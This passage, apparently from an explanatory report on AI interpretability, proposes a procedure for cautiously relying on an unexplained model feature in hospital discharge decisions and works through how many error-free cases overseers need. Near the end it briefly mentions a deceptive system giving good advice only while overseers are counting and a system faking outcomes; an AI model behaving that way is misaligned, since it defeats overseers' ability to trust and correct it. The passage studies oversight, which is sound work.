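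Under Microscope AI, people also can't use whatever they fail to understand in a model. Nobody learned which features the knee-pain network used, so doctors would get nothing from it under a strict version of the proposal.

### A procedure for an unexplained feature

None of these methods would currently settle what to do about a feature like I87. The procedure below is this report's own suggestion, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

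1. Record the feature before relying on it. Save the model and SAE versions, the inputs that activate it most, the purpose it would serve and the outcomes it predicts. Give it a neutral name such as "I87", because a name like "frailty" would discourage people from looking for other explanations.
2. Test it for shortcuts. Change the suspected cues, try data from places with different equipment and habits, and train another SAE from a new random start.
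3. Limit reliance in proportion to the harm an error would do. At first, let the feature prompt an extra check but never cancel one.
4. Widen reliance only as independent outcomes come in. A death or an emergency readmission would count, but a diagnosis by a doctor who had seen the program's score would not.

The hospital program that recommends discharging patients shows how the last two steps fit together. With the costs assumed earlier, the doctors should follow it only if it is wrong in less than about 2% of the cases where they disagree. They can collect evidence without added risk by keeping those patients overnight, as they would have anyway, and recording who needed care.

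To be 95% confident that the program's error rate in disagreements is below *e*, the doctors need roughly 3/*e* disagreements in a row in which the program makes no error. For a 2% error rate, that is about 150 patients, or about 240 if the program makes one mistake. When the program recommends keeping a patient and the doctors don't, they could start following its recommendation almost at once.

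The procedure works badly when outcomes take a long time to appear. The pathologists' patients needed about eight years of follow-up, and few hospitals would still be using the same model by then. A new model might use the feature differently, so the count would have to start again.

Rare but serious errors are even harder to rule out. If a mistake did 10,000 times as much harm as needless caution, overseers would need about 30,000 disagreements without an error. Even that record would apply only to similar cases. KataGo had an excellent record until an opponent began building rings on purpose, and a deceptive system could give good advice only while its overseers were counting. Overseers also can't count outcomes that the system can fake, as in the vault example.

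When an error is irreversible, the first failure may already be disastrous, and there may be no earlier cases to count. Overseers following the procedure would then never rely on the feature. That is sensible if they can safely do nothing, but if ignoring a correct warning would be just as disastrous, the procedure gives them no way to decide.
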